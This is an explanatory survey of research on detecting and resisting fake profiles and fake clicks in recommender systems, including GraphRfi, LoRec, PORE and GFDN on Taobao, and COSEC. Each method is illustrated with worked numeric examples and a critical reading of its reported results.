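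Choosing the size of the noise may be harder in practice. *Towards Robust Recommendation* and Wang, Wu and colleagues both call it the main difficulty with adversarial training. He and colleagues chose ε by accuracy on held-out clicks, which any shop can do. But accuracy doesn't measure whether the chosen value also resists fake profiles, and a shop can't use the target hit ratio because it doesn't know which product an attacker will promote. In the PamaCF experiments, the two goals agreed fairly well. Accuracy and robustness both improved as ρ increased, with the best accuracy between 0.7 and 0.9. Raising λ above 1 added little protection and slowly reduced accuracy. To check this on its own data, a shop would have to simulate attacks on its own products and measure their effect.

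## Detecting fake profiles during training: GraphRfi and the attackers who adapt to it

Unlike adversarial training, detection requires identifying the fake profiles. This works only if they differ from genuine ones in a way the platform knows about, so attackers have a reason to remove that difference.

### Fakes that are too much alike

An attacker who needs several hundred fake profiles usually writes a program to generate them. Each profile rates the target item and some filler items chosen by a fixed rule. The profiles closely resemble one another and reflect little of the tastes that real customers share. Bhaskar Mehta's *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering* (2007) uses these two traits to detect fakes without labelled examples. It relies on principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising a large table by its few dominant patterns.

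The detector first rescales each customer's ratings to an average of zero and a spread of one, so that generous and harsh raters become comparable. It then computes the covariance between every pair of customers, which is positive if they like the same things, negative if their tastes are opposed and near zero if their tastes are unrelated. From these covariances it extracts the principal components, the patterns that explain most of the agreement and disagreement. A customer's loading on a component measures how strongly she follows that pattern. The detector adds up the squares of each customer's loadings on the first few components and flags the customers with the smallest totals.

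Suppose a shop sells a tent, a stove, a novel and a biography. After rescaling, Ana and Ben each have the ratings (1, 1, −1, −1), Cara and Dan have (−1, −1, 1, 1), and two fake profiles have (1, −1, 1, −1). Ana's covariance is 1 with Ben, −1 with Cara and 0 with either fake. The first principal component separates campers from readers. Ana and Ben have loadings of 0.5 on it, Cara and Dan have −0.5, and the fakes have 0. The detector correctly flags the two fakes because their squared loadings are 0, while each real customer's is 0.25.

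If the attacker adds six such fakes instead of two, they outnumber the four customers, and the first component reflects the fakes' ratings instead. Ana's loading on it is then zero, so the detector flags her. This is unlikely across a whole platform, where genuine tastes dominate, but more likely in a small niche. An easier way to evade the detector is to copy Ana's ratings for the filler items, which gives a fake nearly the same loadings as hers. The operator also has to decide how many accounts to flag, because the method only ranks them.

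### GraphRfi: less weight for suspects

Deleting flagged accounts also removes some genuine customers. In *GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection* (2020), Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues propose reducing the influence of suspicious accounts instead. Their system, GraphRfi, trains a recommender and a fraud classifier together, and each uses the other's output.

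The recommender is a graph neural network, which builds a customer's embedding from the products she rated and a product's embedding from the people who rated it. It predicts star ratings. The classifier is a small forest of five decision trees that estimates the probability $P_u$ that user $u$ is genuine. Both learn by minimising one loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{(u,v)\in\mathcal{E}} P_u\,(r'_{uv}-r_{uv})^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{fraud},$$

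where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of recorded ratings, $r_{uv}$ is the rating that user $u$ gave item $v$, $r'_{uv}$ is the predicted rating, and $\mathcal{L}_{fraud}$ measures how badly the classifier's probabilities fit the known labels. Say an account gives the kettle five stars where the recommender predicts two. The squared error is 9. If the classifier considers the account 95% likely to be genuine, it adds 8.55 to the sum, and training will push the kettle's predicted rating up. At 5% it adds 0.45 and has almost no pull.

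The classifier starts with behavioural features such as how many products a user rated, how extreme and varied the ratings are, how many days separate the first and last, and how long the username is. GraphRfi adds the recommender's average squared error on the user's ratings. Genuine customers are expected to be consistent and therefore predictable, so large errors make an account suspicious. But a genuine customer with eccentric taste is also hard to predict, and the more her weight is reduced, the less the recommender learns about her.

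Zhang and colleagues tested GraphRfi on 32,393 Yelp users and 12,630 Amazon reviewers of films and television. Fraudsters made up 30% of each set. The classifier reached a precision of 98.9% and a recall of 99.2% on Yelp, and 96.7% and 98.6% on Amazon. The recommender's predictions were 0.8% more accurate than matrix factorisation's when the training data contained no fraudsters, and 15.5% more accurate when all the fraudsters were included.

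The detection scores are less impressive than they look. If 0.1% of profiles were fake, as in the earlier base-rate example, the Yelp error rates would give a precision of about 17%. The Amazon labels are also questionable. A reviewer counted as a fraudster if fewer than 30% of the votes on their reviews were "helpful", and as genuine if more than 70% were. This measures whether readers liked the reviews, and the share of helpful votes is also one of the classifier's input features. The Yelp labels come from Yelp's own filter, so GraphRfi mostly learned to imitate that filter.

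The tests of specific attacks have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues simulated the attacks by rewriting the ratings of accounts already labelled as fraudulent. Nothing suggests that they changed the usernames, dates and votes, so the classifier could have recognised these accounts by features that a new attacker's accounts wouldn't share. The tests also measured the accuracy of predicted ratings, not how many people would see a promoted product.

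### What happens when the labels are wrong

GraphRfi depends on labels, and a platform under a new attack has labels for only some of the fake profiles. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2022) study this weakness in *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection*. Their attacker has full knowledge of the platform's data and recommendation algorithm and can add a limited number of accounts with at most 15 ratings each. The attack, MetaC, searches for the fake ratings that would most increase the target items' hit ratio after the platform retrains. The defender has correctly identified 30% of the fakes and treats the other 70% as normal users.

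Lai and colleagues tracked the suspicion scores during training. The fakes with correct labels kept high scores. The scores of the mislabelled fakes fell steadily until they were close to those of real customers, because the classifier is trained to reproduce its labels, including the wrong ones. GraphRfi then gave these accounts nearly full weight. MetaC promoted its targets more than any other attack they tried on GraphRfi, especially on Amazon data. It succeeded without trying to make its profiles inconspicuous, since the labelling mistakes had already done so.

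Removing the fakes the defender had identified didn't reliably help and sometimes made things worse. The classifier learned less without those accounts as examples of what a fake looks like.

The repaired method, Posterior-Detection Recommender (PDR), treats each label as uncertain. An account labelled "normal" starts with a 20% probability of being fake, and one labelled "fake" starts with a 1% probability of being genuine. A neural network estimates the probability that an account is fake from its behaviour. Where the network is confident, PDR moves the starting probability 5% of the way towards the network's estimate. For example, if the network gives an account labelled "normal" a 90% probability of being fake, the starting probability rises from 0.20 to 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.235. These corrections start once the network classifies reasonably well, but before it can memorise the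 labels.

Lai and colleagues also attached both types of detector to matrix factorisation, where the results are clearest. The table shows the percentage of users who had an average target in their top ten after the attacker added fake profiles equal in number to 1% of users. "Fixed labels" refers to a detector trained like GraphRfi's. PoisonT is the attack called DP in the PamaCF experiments.

| Data and attack | Before the attack | No defence | Fixed labels | PDR |
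|---|---|---|---|---|
| YelpCHI, PoisonT | 21.4 | 30.2 | 26.5 | 25.2 |
| YelpCHI, MetaC | 21.4 | 70.1 | 33.9 | 30.9 |
| Amazon Movies, PoisonT | 18.3 | 35.2 | 28.2 | 20.0 |
| Amazon Movies, MetaC | 18.3 | 60.6 | 56.3 | 53.9 |

On YelpCHI, which covers restaurants and hotels in Chicago, the detector with fixed labels removed about 74% of the increase that MetaC caused, and PDR removed 80%. On the Amazon data, they removed 10% and 16%. PDR did much better against PoisonT on Amazon, where it removed 90% of the increase. PDR improved on fixed labels in every comparison, but against MetaC, the strongest attack, the improvement was only two or three percentage points, and neither detector helped much on Amazon.

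These hit ratios are hundreds of times higher than those in the PamaCF tests, partly because the attacker knows much more. The data also made the attack easy. YelpCHI has only 201 businesses, so a top-ten list holds 5% of the catalogue. Its 38,063 users gave fewer than two ratings each on average, so 380 fake users with 15 ratings each make up 1% of the accounts but about 8% of all ratings. On Amazon, the average target was on exactly 20.0% of top-50 lists before any attack. With five targets, that average would result if one target were on every user's list and the other four were on none. The Amazon averages may therefore depend on whether one or two items enter nearly every list at once, and Lai and colleagues report large variance on that dataset.

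PDR has also had an easier test than GraphRfi, because the attacks seem to have targeted GraphRfi and ordinary matrix factorisation. Lai and colleagues describe no attack that tries to mislead PDR's label corrections. An attacker who knew about them could try to create fake profiles that the network confidently classifies as genuine. The correction would then make the mistake worse.

### LoRec: asking a language model about a shopping history

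A detector trained on known attacks may not catch new ones. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *LoRec* that some attacks use a model's own predictions to choose the fake clicks. Such fakes are easy to predict, so they lack GraphRfi's main warning sign. LoRec, from the group that later developed PamaCF, tries to supplement examples of known fakes with a large language model's general knowledge.

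LoRec protects sequential recommenders, which predict a customer's next click from the order of her earlier ones. For each account, it gives Llama 2, a 2023 language model, the titles and categories of the products in the account's history and prompts it to estimate how likely the user is to be a fraudster. LoRec then takes the model's internal representation of the history, a list of numbers, rather than its answer, and trains a separate classifier both to produce similar lists and to tell known fakes from everyone else. The classifier also receives the recommender's embeddings, so it combines general information about the history with details of how this recommender responds to it.

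The classifier's probabilities then determine each account's weight. At regular intervals LoRec compares every account with the average probability. Accounts above the average lose one point, and the rest share out the lost points equally. If 200 of 1,000 accounts are above the average, each of them loses 1 and each of the other 800 gains 0.25. The weight in training is

$$w_u = \frac{\sigma(\xi_u)}{\sigma(\hat\xi)},$$

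where $\xi_u$ is the account's current points, $\hat\xi$ is the number it started with, and σ is the squeezing function from BPR. Suppose every account starts with 2 points, and the 200/800 split holds for five rounds. An account that is above the average every time ends at −3, with a weight of 0.05. One that is above it once ends at 2 − 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, with its weight back at 1. Occasional false alarms therefore do no lasting harm, though a genuine customer whom the classifier suspects every time loses her influence just as a fake does. Some accounts are always above the average, so LoRec penalises somebody even when there has been no attack.

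Zhang and colleagues prove that, under this rule, fake profiles lose weight on average and genuine users gain it. The proof assumes that fakes have a higher average estimated probability of being fake than genuine users do, and that most genuine users score low while a few score high. These assumptions are reasonable for attackers who don't know about LoRec, but an adaptive attacker would try to break them.

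The experiments used Amazon reviews of video games (61,521 users) and art supplies (71,364 users), and a version of MIND with 152,909 users. Zhang and colleagues trained the detectors only on examples of the bandwagon attack, then tested them against that attack and three others, each with a budget of 1% and five very unpopular targets. Each cell gives the target hit ratio for top-50 lists, in percent, in this order: no defence, GraphRfi, a classifier that receives only the language model's output, and LoRec.

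| Data | Bandwagon (known) | Random | DP | Rev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.904 / 0.895 / 0.235 / 0.105 | 0.889 / 0.819 / 0.303 / 0.068 | 0.458 / 0.506 / 0.319 / 0.103 | 0.858 / 0.950 / 0.432 / 0.080 |
| Arts | 4.078 / 3.542 / 0.679 / 0.436 | 5.646 / 5.331 / 1.338 / 0.576 | 1.978 / 1.814 / 0.790 / 0.440 | out of memory |
| MIND | 0.259 / 0.206 / 0.219 / 0.012 | 0.215 / 0.118 / 0.044 / 0.005 | 0.099 / 0.123 / 0.051 / 0.004 | out of memory |

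LoRec cut the hit ratio of the unseen attacks by 78% to 98%, about as much as it did for the known attack. Under the random attack on Games, an average target reached about 550 people without a defence and about 40 with LoRec. The random attack is quite similar to the bandwagon attack, since both pad their profiles by a simple rule. The results for DP and Rev are therefore better evidence that LoRec generalises. On clean MIND data, LoRec did not reduce accuracy, while APR lowered the share of next clicks correctly predicted in the top ten from 11.3% to 10.3%.

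GraphRfi did so badly that the comparison may not be fair. On Games, it made two of the unseen attacks slightly more successful, which fits the argument that it can't generalise. But it also reduced the bandwagon attack by only 1%, even though it had learned from examples of that attack, so its problem is more basic than generalisation. GraphRfi was designed for star ratings and rich behavioural features, and Zhang and colleagues had to adapt it to sequences of clicks, which may explain the poor results.

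The paper's averages also need a correction. It reports that LoRec reduced the hit ratio on Arts by 51.63% compared with the best competing defence, but the hit ratios in its results table imply a reduction of about 82% when calculated the way the paper does for Games. This particular error understates LoRec's improvement.

None of these attackers knew that a language model would check their fake histories. An attacker who knew could run candidate histories through a similar model and keep the least suspicious ones, but nobody seems to have published a test of LoRec against this attack. A shop with ten million accounts would also have to run a language model on ten million histories, and run it again as those histories grow.

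### Very small and well-hidden attacks

All the defences so far faced attackers with hundreds of accounts or more. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how few accounts an attacker needs. The attack promotes a target product by associating it in the data with another product that is easier to recommend to the intended audience. The attacker has part of the platform's data but doesn't know its model.

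The experiments added fake accounts equal to 0.1% or 0.05% of the users in the attacker's part of the data. With Amazon books, 0.1% was ten accounts, which put the target book in the top 20 recommendations for 1.14% of the intended audience. Five accounts reached 0.38%. An older attack using ten accounts reached nobody. On a platform with a million users, 0.05% would be 500 accounts.

The absolute effect was small. Every result for books in the main comparison is a multiple of 0.0952%, or one person in 1,050. If the audience had 1,050 members, ten accounts reached twelve of them and five accounts reached four. The attack was also helped by the audience's similar tastes. With a random audience and the same recommender, a weighted form of matrix factorisation, the five-account attack reached 0.01%. On MovieLens, the gain at the lower budget is hard to distinguish from noise. The target film's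 hit ratio rose from 5.8% to 6.2%, but two measurements without any attack differed by almost half a percentage point. IndirectAD shows that an attack can have a measurable effect when fake accounts make up less than the 1% of users that most studies assume. Whether the effect grows in proportion on a large platform is still unknown.

Mao and colleagues also tested whether existing methods could find the fakes. One detector, *Catch the Black Sheep* (2015), starts with a few suspicious actions and spreads the suspicion through the graph of users and items. Its area under the curve was at most 0.22, compared with 0.5 for random guessing, so it rated the fakes as less suspicious than most real customers. Reversing its ranking would give at least 0.78, which shows that the fakes did differ detectably from real customers, but a platform couldn't have known in advance to reverse it.

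They then built a detector for IndirectAD's weak point, the unusual combinations of products in its profiles. At the 0.1% budget it scored 0.72, compared with 0.60 for the older attack. When only 30% of the fakes contained the telltale combination, the detector's score dropped to 0.61, but the attack's hit ratio also fell, from 0.74% to 0.40%. The attacker had to give up almost half of the effect to become about as hard to detect as the older attack. Even a score of 0.72 is of little use for finding individual accounts, because a typical fake would still look less suspicious than 28% of real customers, or about 6,000 accounts in a system with roughly 22,000 users.

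Concealment also weakened large attacks in the experiments by Lai and colleagues. One attack they tested, Trial Attack, trains its fake profiles against a model built to tell them from real ones. With fakes equal to 0.5% of YelpCHI users, it put the average target on 64% of top-50 lists, compared with 53% for the random attack, which doesn't disguise its profiles. At 2%, Trial Attack reached 79% and the random attack reached 91%. So a detector that attackers can evade is still useful to a platform, because evading it limits what they can achieve with many fake profiles.

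Mao and colleagues say that they tested no production defence. Real platforms also check how accounts register, whether the timing of their clicks is plausible and how they connect to one another. Searching for whole groups of accounts, as Taobao does, uses evidence that a single profile doesn't contain. Mao and colleagues suggest that defenders watch for sudden changes in which products appear together in customers' histories, especially when one of the products is obscure. This avoids the problem of ranking 22,000 individuals, since a handful of fakes can stand out among the few genuine customers of an unpopular book.

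### A guarantee against any set of fakes

Every detector above depends on fakes having some recognisable property. *PORE* doesn't depend on one, because it proves a limit on the damage a given number of fakes can do, whatever they rate. A recommender is (e, r)-provably robust for a user if at least r items from a chosen set stay on her top-N list whenever the attacker adds at most e accounts. The set can be the list she would get without an attack, or the products she is known to like.

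The method draws many small random samples of users and trains a separate recommender on each. If fakes are rare, most samples contain none, so the recommenders trained on those samples are unaffected. Each recommender votes for its best item for every user in its sample, and the items with the most votes make up the user's final list. On a dataset of 6,040 MovieLens users, *PORE* trained 100,000 recommenders on 500 users each. Ana would be in about 8% of the samples, so about 8,300 recommenders would vote on her list.

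A simplified version of the proof shows how the guarantee works. If an attacker adds one fake account, it appears in about 8.3% of the samples that include Ana, and in the worst case the attacker controls the votes of the recommenders trained on those samples. A film that had 20% of Ana's votes keeps at least 18.3%, because its support in the clean samples is unchanged. A rival that had 5% can rise to 12.8% at most, so it can't overtake the film. With two fake accounts, the film might drop to 16.8% and the rival might rise to 20.0%, so the film's lead is no longer guaranteed.

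However, one film overtaking another doesn't displace all ten films on Ana's list. Each recommender casts only one vote for Ana's list, so it can't raise two films at once. *PORE* accounts for this by considering all ten places together, which makes its guarantees much stronger than those of an earlier method that treats each item separately. On a dataset of ten million ratings, the earlier method could guarantee nothing once a single fake profile was added.

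Even so, *PORE* guarantees few good recommendations. Without any attack, about 2.6 of the ten films it recommended on the 6,040-user dataset were in the user's held-out ratings, or 3.6 with a better underlying recommender. These figures were close to or better than those from ordinary training, so the voting itself reduces accuracy little. But they are also roughly the upper limit on how many good recommendations *PORE* can guarantee, and the guaranteed number falls as fake profiles are added.

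Seventeen fake accounts, 0.28% of the users, are enough to reduce the guarantee to zero for a list on which no film had more than 30% of the votes. With that many fakes, 77% of the recommenders that vote on Ana's list have trained on at least one. The attacker could split those votes among ten films of his choice, at 7.7% each. A film that originally had 30% of Ana's votes would keep only 6.9% and could lose its place. If fakes made up 1% of the users, more than 99% of the recommenders would have trained on one. Training each recommender on a smaller sample would help, but a recommender that learns from 50 people doesn't work well, and *PORE* acknowledges this trade-off.

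The proof assumes the worst case, in which each fake account rates the entire catalogue. On the smaller MovieLens dataset, one such account could submit 1,682 ratings, equal to 1.7% of all the genuine ones, and any platform would notice that. Limiting the number of ratings per account could therefore give better guarantees. Calculating r requires data known to be free of fakes, which a platform that suspects an attack doesn't have. Training 100,000 recommenders also takes a lot of computation, although they can be trained in parallel, and *PORE* used only 1,000 for the dataset of ten million ratings.

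*PORE*'s guarantees do little to stop a seller who wants to promote a kettle. Even if *PORE* could guarantee nine of the ten items on every customer's list, the kettle could take the tenth place on all of them, for a target hit ratio of 100%. Preventing this requires an upper limit on how many people see a target item, which *PORE* leaves to future work.

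## Finding groups of fake clickers on Taobao

GraphRfi and LoRec assess one account at a time. This is a weakness when somebody pays a group of people to click, because each account can look ordinary even though the group as a whole does not. Researchers working with Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform, have therefore tried to detect whole groups.

### Riding on a popular product

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems*, named the attack "Ride Item's Coattails" and proposed the first detector designed for it. Like the fake accounts that promoted the kettle earlier, the members of a group click on a few popular products and on the poor one they want to promote, so the recommender learns to associate the products. *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks* had already studied a general version of the attack in 2017, including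 attackers who know only the recommendation lists that a site publishes.

A common measure of how closely two products are related shows why this works. It divides the number of customers they share by the square root of the product of their customer counts. If a tent and a stove each have 10,000 customers and share 400, their score is 400 / 10,000 = 0.04. Suppose a kettle has 25 customers, all fake, who all clicked on the tent too. Its score with the tent is about 25 / 500 = 0.05, so the kettle appears more closely related to the tent than the stove does. The division is meant to stop bestsellers from looking related to everything, but it also lets a small group have a large effect on an obscure product's score.

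Individual fake accounts are hard to spot. In the Taobao data described below, the average customer has about three recorded clicks, so a fake account with four doesn't stand out. Three of those four clicks are on bestsellers, which a recommender predicts people will click on.

The coincidence appears only when we compare accounts. Suppose one in twenty genuine kettle customers also clicks on a particular tent, stove and lamp. The chance that three independent customers all do so is 1 in 8,000, and for ten customers it is about 1 in 10 trillion. Large groups therefore stand out much more than small ones. If a platform had 380,000 products with three customers each, we would expect about 48 products whose three customers all shared such a pattern by chance. Real customers also aren't independent, since families, clubs and viewers of the same video often click on the same things.

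### Bicliques, and a hiking club

To search for groups, researchers represent the click records as a graph, with customers on one side, products on the other and a line for each click. A biclique is a set of customers and a set of products in which every customer has clicked on every product. RICD, the detector by Li and colleagues, looks for groups that form a biclique or nearly do. Its parameters $k_1$ and $k_2$ set the minimum number of customers and products in a group. A third parameter, α, apparently sets how complete the pattern has to be, with α = 1 requiring every click.

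In this small example, three fake accounts promote the kettle. Ana, Ben and Cara belong to a hiking club and are buying equipment for the same trip.

| Customer | Tent | Stove | Lamp | Kettle | Rope | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake 1 | × | × | × | × | | |
| Fake 2 | × | × | × | × | | |
| Fake 3 | × | × | × | × | | |
| Ana | × | × | × | | × | |
| Ben | × | × | × | | × | |
| Cara | × | × | × | | × | |
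| Dan | × | | | | | × |

With α = 1, $k_1$ = 3 and $k_2$ = 4, the detector flags the three fakes with the tent, stove, lamp and kettle. It also flags the hiking club with the tent, stove, lamp and rope. It therefore catches all 12 fake clicks but wrongly flags 12 genuine ones. The detector can't separate the two groups using the graph alone, because they have the same shape.

Changing the thresholds doesn't fix this. With $k_1$ = 4 and $k_2$ = 3, neither group of three is large enough by itself, but all six campers together form a biclique with the tent, stove and lamp. The detector then flags 18 clicks on popular products and misses the three clicks on the kettle, the only ones that promote it. Other information could separate the groups, such as whether the accounts bought anything, how old they are and whether their clicks all came within a few minutes.

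Searching for bicliques can also take a very long time. Thirty customers can form about a billion subsets, and the Taobao graph has almost a million customers. *On Finding Dense Subgraphs in Bipartite Graphs* (2018) notes that finding the biclique with the most edges is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. It proposes searching instead for a restricted kind of biclique, which an algorithm can find in time proportional to the size of the graph. The paper describes this search as robust to deliberate camouflage.

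A simpler alternative is to compute a core. The program deletes every customer who clicked fewer than, say, two products and every product with fewer than five customers. These deletions can push other customers and products below the thresholds, so the program repeats the process until nothing changes. Unlike a biclique, a core doesn't require all its customers to have clicked the same products. In the example, the core contains Ana, Ben, Cara and the three fakes, along with the tent, stove and lamp. The kettle is deleted because it has only three customers.

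### Adding what the platform knows about accounts and products

*Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines the graph with attributes of customers and products, such as the number of purchases. Its system, GFDN, classifies individual clicks, so a platform could delete the fake ones and keep the rest of an account's history.

It first computes 11 cores. Each requires at least two products per customer, and the minimum number of customers per product rises from one to eleven. Every customer and product gets a list of 11 yes-or-no values recording which cores it belongs to. The kettle in the example belongs to the cores that require one, two or three customers, and the tent to those that require up to six. The tent starts with seven customers, but the novel drops out because it has only one. That leaves Dan with a single product, so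 he drops out too, leaving the tent with six customers. These lists describe how busy each part of the graph is, and computing them doesn't require searching for bicliques.

GFDN then combines each customer's list with her attributes and compresses them into an embedding. It sorts the embeddings into 32 communities of similar customers, while a graph neural network passes information between customers and the products they clicked. It uses the result to estimate the probability that each customer is a fraudster. It then combines this probability with the customer's communities and the core lists and attributes of both the customer and the product to estimate the probability that a click is fake. GFDN learns to classify customers and clicks at the same time, with extra weight on the examples it gets most wrong, because fakes are rare in the training data.

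This could help the hiking club. If Ana and her friends have bought things before and the fake clickers haven't, the system can learn to treat the two groups differently. It needs labelled examples, whereas RICD needs only the graph.

### Results on Taobao's clicks

Yu and colleagues tested the system on 3,085,653 clicks by 996,090 Taobao customers on 381,611 products. A second dataset, which Alibaba released for a public competition, has 1,050,000 clicks by 532,345 customers on 239,840 products. The table gives precision, recall and accuracy in percent, where accuracy is the share of all labelled clicks that a method classified correctly. FRAUDAR, a 2016 method, looks for unusually dense parts of a graph. The competition winner's method uses only attributes.

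| Method | Taobao: precision / recall / accuracy | Competition: precision / recall / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FRAUDAR | 14.8 / 99.3 / 14.8 | 11.2 / 99.6 / 11.2 |
| RICD | 48.3 / 100.0 / 84.1 | 39.1 / 61.7 / 84.8 |
| Competition winner | 56.1 / 75.8 / 87.5 | 45.3 / 65.8 / 87.2 |
| Best single core | 84.2 / 77.7 / 94.5 | 50.9 / 84.2 / 89.1 |
| GFDN | 92.5 / 98.1 / 98.5 | 61.5 / 87.5 / 92.4 |

GFDN did best overall on both datasets, though almost four in ten of its flags on the competition data were wrong. FRAUDAR flagged nearly everything.

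RICD's perfect recall on the Taobao data is less impressive than it looks, because RICD flagged every click by anyone who had clicked on two or more products, including people like Dan. Yu and colleagues got its best result with $k_1$ = 1 and $k_2$ = 2, and a single customer with two products counts as a biclique under those settings. Raising the thresholds so that RICD searched for actual groups made it less accurate in this test, because it then missed fake clicks on unpopular products.

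GFDN's advantage on the Taobao data seems to come mostly from the core lists. Removing them lowered F1, a score that combines precision and recall, from 95.2% to 68.7%, while removing the attributes lowered it only to 92.1%. The attributes mattered more on the competition data, where removing them lowered F1 from 72.3% to 64.0%. Leaving the communities out of the final step lowered F1 by one point on the Taobao data and two on the competition data. GFDN did concentrate the fraudsters in a few communities, but it evidently got most of the same information from the cores.

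Yu and colleagues report that RICD took around 100,000 times as long as GFDN to classify the test clicks. If GFDN needed a tenth of a second, RICD would need almost three hours. Computing a single core took about as long as GFDN or slightly less. These times exclude training. The comparison may also be unfair to RICD, because Yu and colleagues used a biclique program from 2018, three years before RICD was published. Li and colleagues describe their own detection as quick.

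### Who labelled the clicks

Only 4.15% of the Taobao clicks, about 128,000, have labels, and 19,000 of those are labelled fake. Taobao's fraud experts labelled some by hand, which is accurate but slow. For others, analysts narrowed the search to dense parts of the graph, then used timing and attributes to help the experts. In these cases they labelled clicks as attacks even when the experts weren't fully convinced. Taobao also hired buyers and sellers to carry out attacks under its own rules, so it knew exactly which clicks were fake.

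Some attacks were labeled partly because they formed dense subgraphs, which favors any detector that looks for density. Attacks that leave no dense subgraph are less likely to be labeled, and missing an unlabeled attack doesn't lower the measured recall.

The test is also easier because Yu and colleagues labelled a click as legitimate whenever its customer or product had only one click in total. RICD, which flagged every customer with two or more products, wrongly flagged 19% of the legitimate clicks. The other 81% must therefore come from customers with a single click, and one of the core features identifies exactly those customers.

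Of every 1,000 labelled Taobao clicks, about 149 are fake and 851 are legitimate. Only about 160 of the legitimate clicks come from customers with several products, which are the harder cases. GFDN wrongly flags about 12 legitimate clicks, an overall false-positive rate of 1.4%. If all 12 are among the harder cases, the rate for those is 7.4%.

The higher false-positive rate, 7.4%, may be closer to what a platform would see. If Yu and colleagues applied their rule to the whole graph, all the unlabelled clicks come from customers with at least two products. If 1% of those clicks were fake, then with a recall of 98%, only about 12% of the flags would be correct. The real false-positive rate could well be lower, because the legitimate clicks that experts labelled may have looked unusually suspicious. Even so, the 92.5% precision in the table isn't a reliable estimate for the whole platform.

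Accuracy is even less informative. A detector that flagged nothing would be about 85% accurate on the labelled Taobao clicks, better than RICD's 84.1%. On the competition data it would be about 89% accurate, better than both RICD and the competition winner. (The results on that data imply that 11% of the test clicks were fake, although the paper's description of the dataset implies 20%.) ATF, an earlier anti-fraud system, reportedly had precision and recall above 0.97 in tests and an accuracy of 98.16% on Taobao. If 1% of the cases it judged on Taobao were fraudulent, flagging nothing would have been more accurate, at 99%.

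It is also unclear how much these systems have helped Taobao. Yu and colleagues write that GFDN helps the platform find more attacks at a lower cost, but they don't report how many it found in live traffic or how many genuine clicks it removed.

### Groups that are smaller or better hidden

Yu and colleagues also tested whether GFDN could find fake accounts that rate products. They added simulated fake accounts, each giving ten ratings, to records from two Bitcoin trading platforms where users rate each other. A single core found all the fakes on both platforms, but only about 64% of the accounts it flagged were fake. GFDN also found them all, with a precision of 80% on one platform and 86% on the other. Labels and attributes thus reduced false positives considerably, although the simulated fakes all followed the same fixed pattern.

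Real attackers can vary their methods. Feng, Yang and colleagues, in *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?*, describe newer attacks that limit their cost and imitate genuine users. *Meet trick with trick* adds that small or well-hidden attacks are very difficult to characterise, and that defenders usually know little beforehand about what to look for. Its detector combines evidence about groups with evidence about individuals, which seems sensible because small groups of genuine customers often behave alike by chance.

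Here too, avoiding detection makes the attack harder. Twenty-five accounts that all click on the same tent create a strong association between the tent and the kettle. If they spread their clicks over 25 different popular products, they no longer form a large biclique, but only one account links each product to the kettle. To make all 25 associations as strong as the original one, the attacker needs many more accounts or many more clicks per account.

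### How a detector ages

Yu and colleagues tested GFDN on clicks from the graph it was trained on. They hid the labels of a random 10% of the labelled clicks, but the system had access to all the customers, products and connections throughout. The test doesn't show how well GFDN would work a month later, after attackers had changed their methods.

Zhang, Sridhar and colleagues reported a test of this kind for a different sort of click fraud in *Identifying Incoherent Search Sessions* (2025). Some websites display a search engine's results and earn money when visitors click on the ads. A dishonest site can use bots to search and click on the ads, which costs advertisers money. Zhang and colleagues worked with Microsoft on a detector called COSEC, which analyses a user's whole search session.

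COSEC is based on the idea that people usually search for one thing at a time. Someone looking for cement may then search for a mixing paddle, while a bot might jump from online degrees to a computer game to a suburb of Milwaukee. COSEC groups searches by cookie and starts a new session after a gap of more than an hour. It turns each query into an embedding, adds the timing, the number of ads shown and the clicks on them, and feeds the sequence to a neural network that produces an incoherence score between 0 and 1.

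Zhang and colleagues trained COSEC on 280,000 sessions from the first two weeks of February, then tested it on other sessions from that period and on 40,000 sessions from each of four weeks in March. Half the sessions in each test were fraudulent.

| Test period | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1–14 February | 95.8% | 92.4% |
| March, week 1 | 94.4% | 87.1% |
| March, week 2 | 93.1% | 94.0% |
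| March, week 3 | 94.2% | 90.8% |
| March, week 4 | 94.1% | 91.7% |

The detector performed worst in the first week of March, when it missed 12.9% of the fraud, compared with 7.6% in February. By the fourth week, its recall was almost back to its original level. Zhang and colleagues attribute the stable precision to the consistent habits of honest users, and the changes in recall to fraudsters who adapt. At least over so short a period, recall probably depends more on which campaigns are active each week than on the age of the model.

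The test may still understate the decline. Zhang and colleagues labelled sessions as fraudulent if the browser details changed partway through, or if the sessions came from websites with the most abnormal traffic. They used the same rules in February and March, so they wouldn't have counted any new kind of fraud that evaded these rules. One campaign did evade them. In February its sessions contained several mobile browser signatures, but after the search engine began rejecting them, the operators used only one signature per session.

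COSEC doesn't use browser signatures, so this change didn't defeat it. In the first week of April, the campaign produced about 111,000 fraudulent sessions a day, and COSEC flagged 87.65% of them. In November, it flagged 6,348 sessions with much more coherent queries, which the fraudsters may have taken from the search engine's suggestions. Microsoft confirmed these were fraudulent, but nobody knows how many similar sessions COSEC missed. Zhang and colleagues expect language models to make convincing search sessions easier to generate, but they leave that problem to future work.

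Investigators examined 500 of COSEC's false positives, sessions it had flagged but that were labeled "honest", and judged 318 of them fraudulent. However, fraud is rarer in practice than in these tests, which lowers precision. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that fraudsters cause about 14% of clicks on search ads. If 14% of sessions were fraudulent, the March error rates would give a precision of about 72%.

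Recall varied more than precision in these results. This is a concern for a shop because staff who review flagged accounts would notice an increase in false positives, but missed fraud generates no flags to review. Zhang and colleagues recommend continually retraining the detector on newly identified fraud, which helps only with the kinds of fraud that someone has identified.

Checking a random sample of unflagged clicks would find fake clicks that the detector missed, but slowly. If 1% of clicks are fake and the detector catches 90% of them, only about one unflagged click in 1,000 is fake. Taobao's staged attacks avoid this problem because the platform knows which clicks are fake. Yu and colleagues consider such attacks too expensive for labeling training data in bulk. But a few hundred staged clicks a month, in patterns the detector hasn't trained on, would be enough to show a large drop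 in recall.

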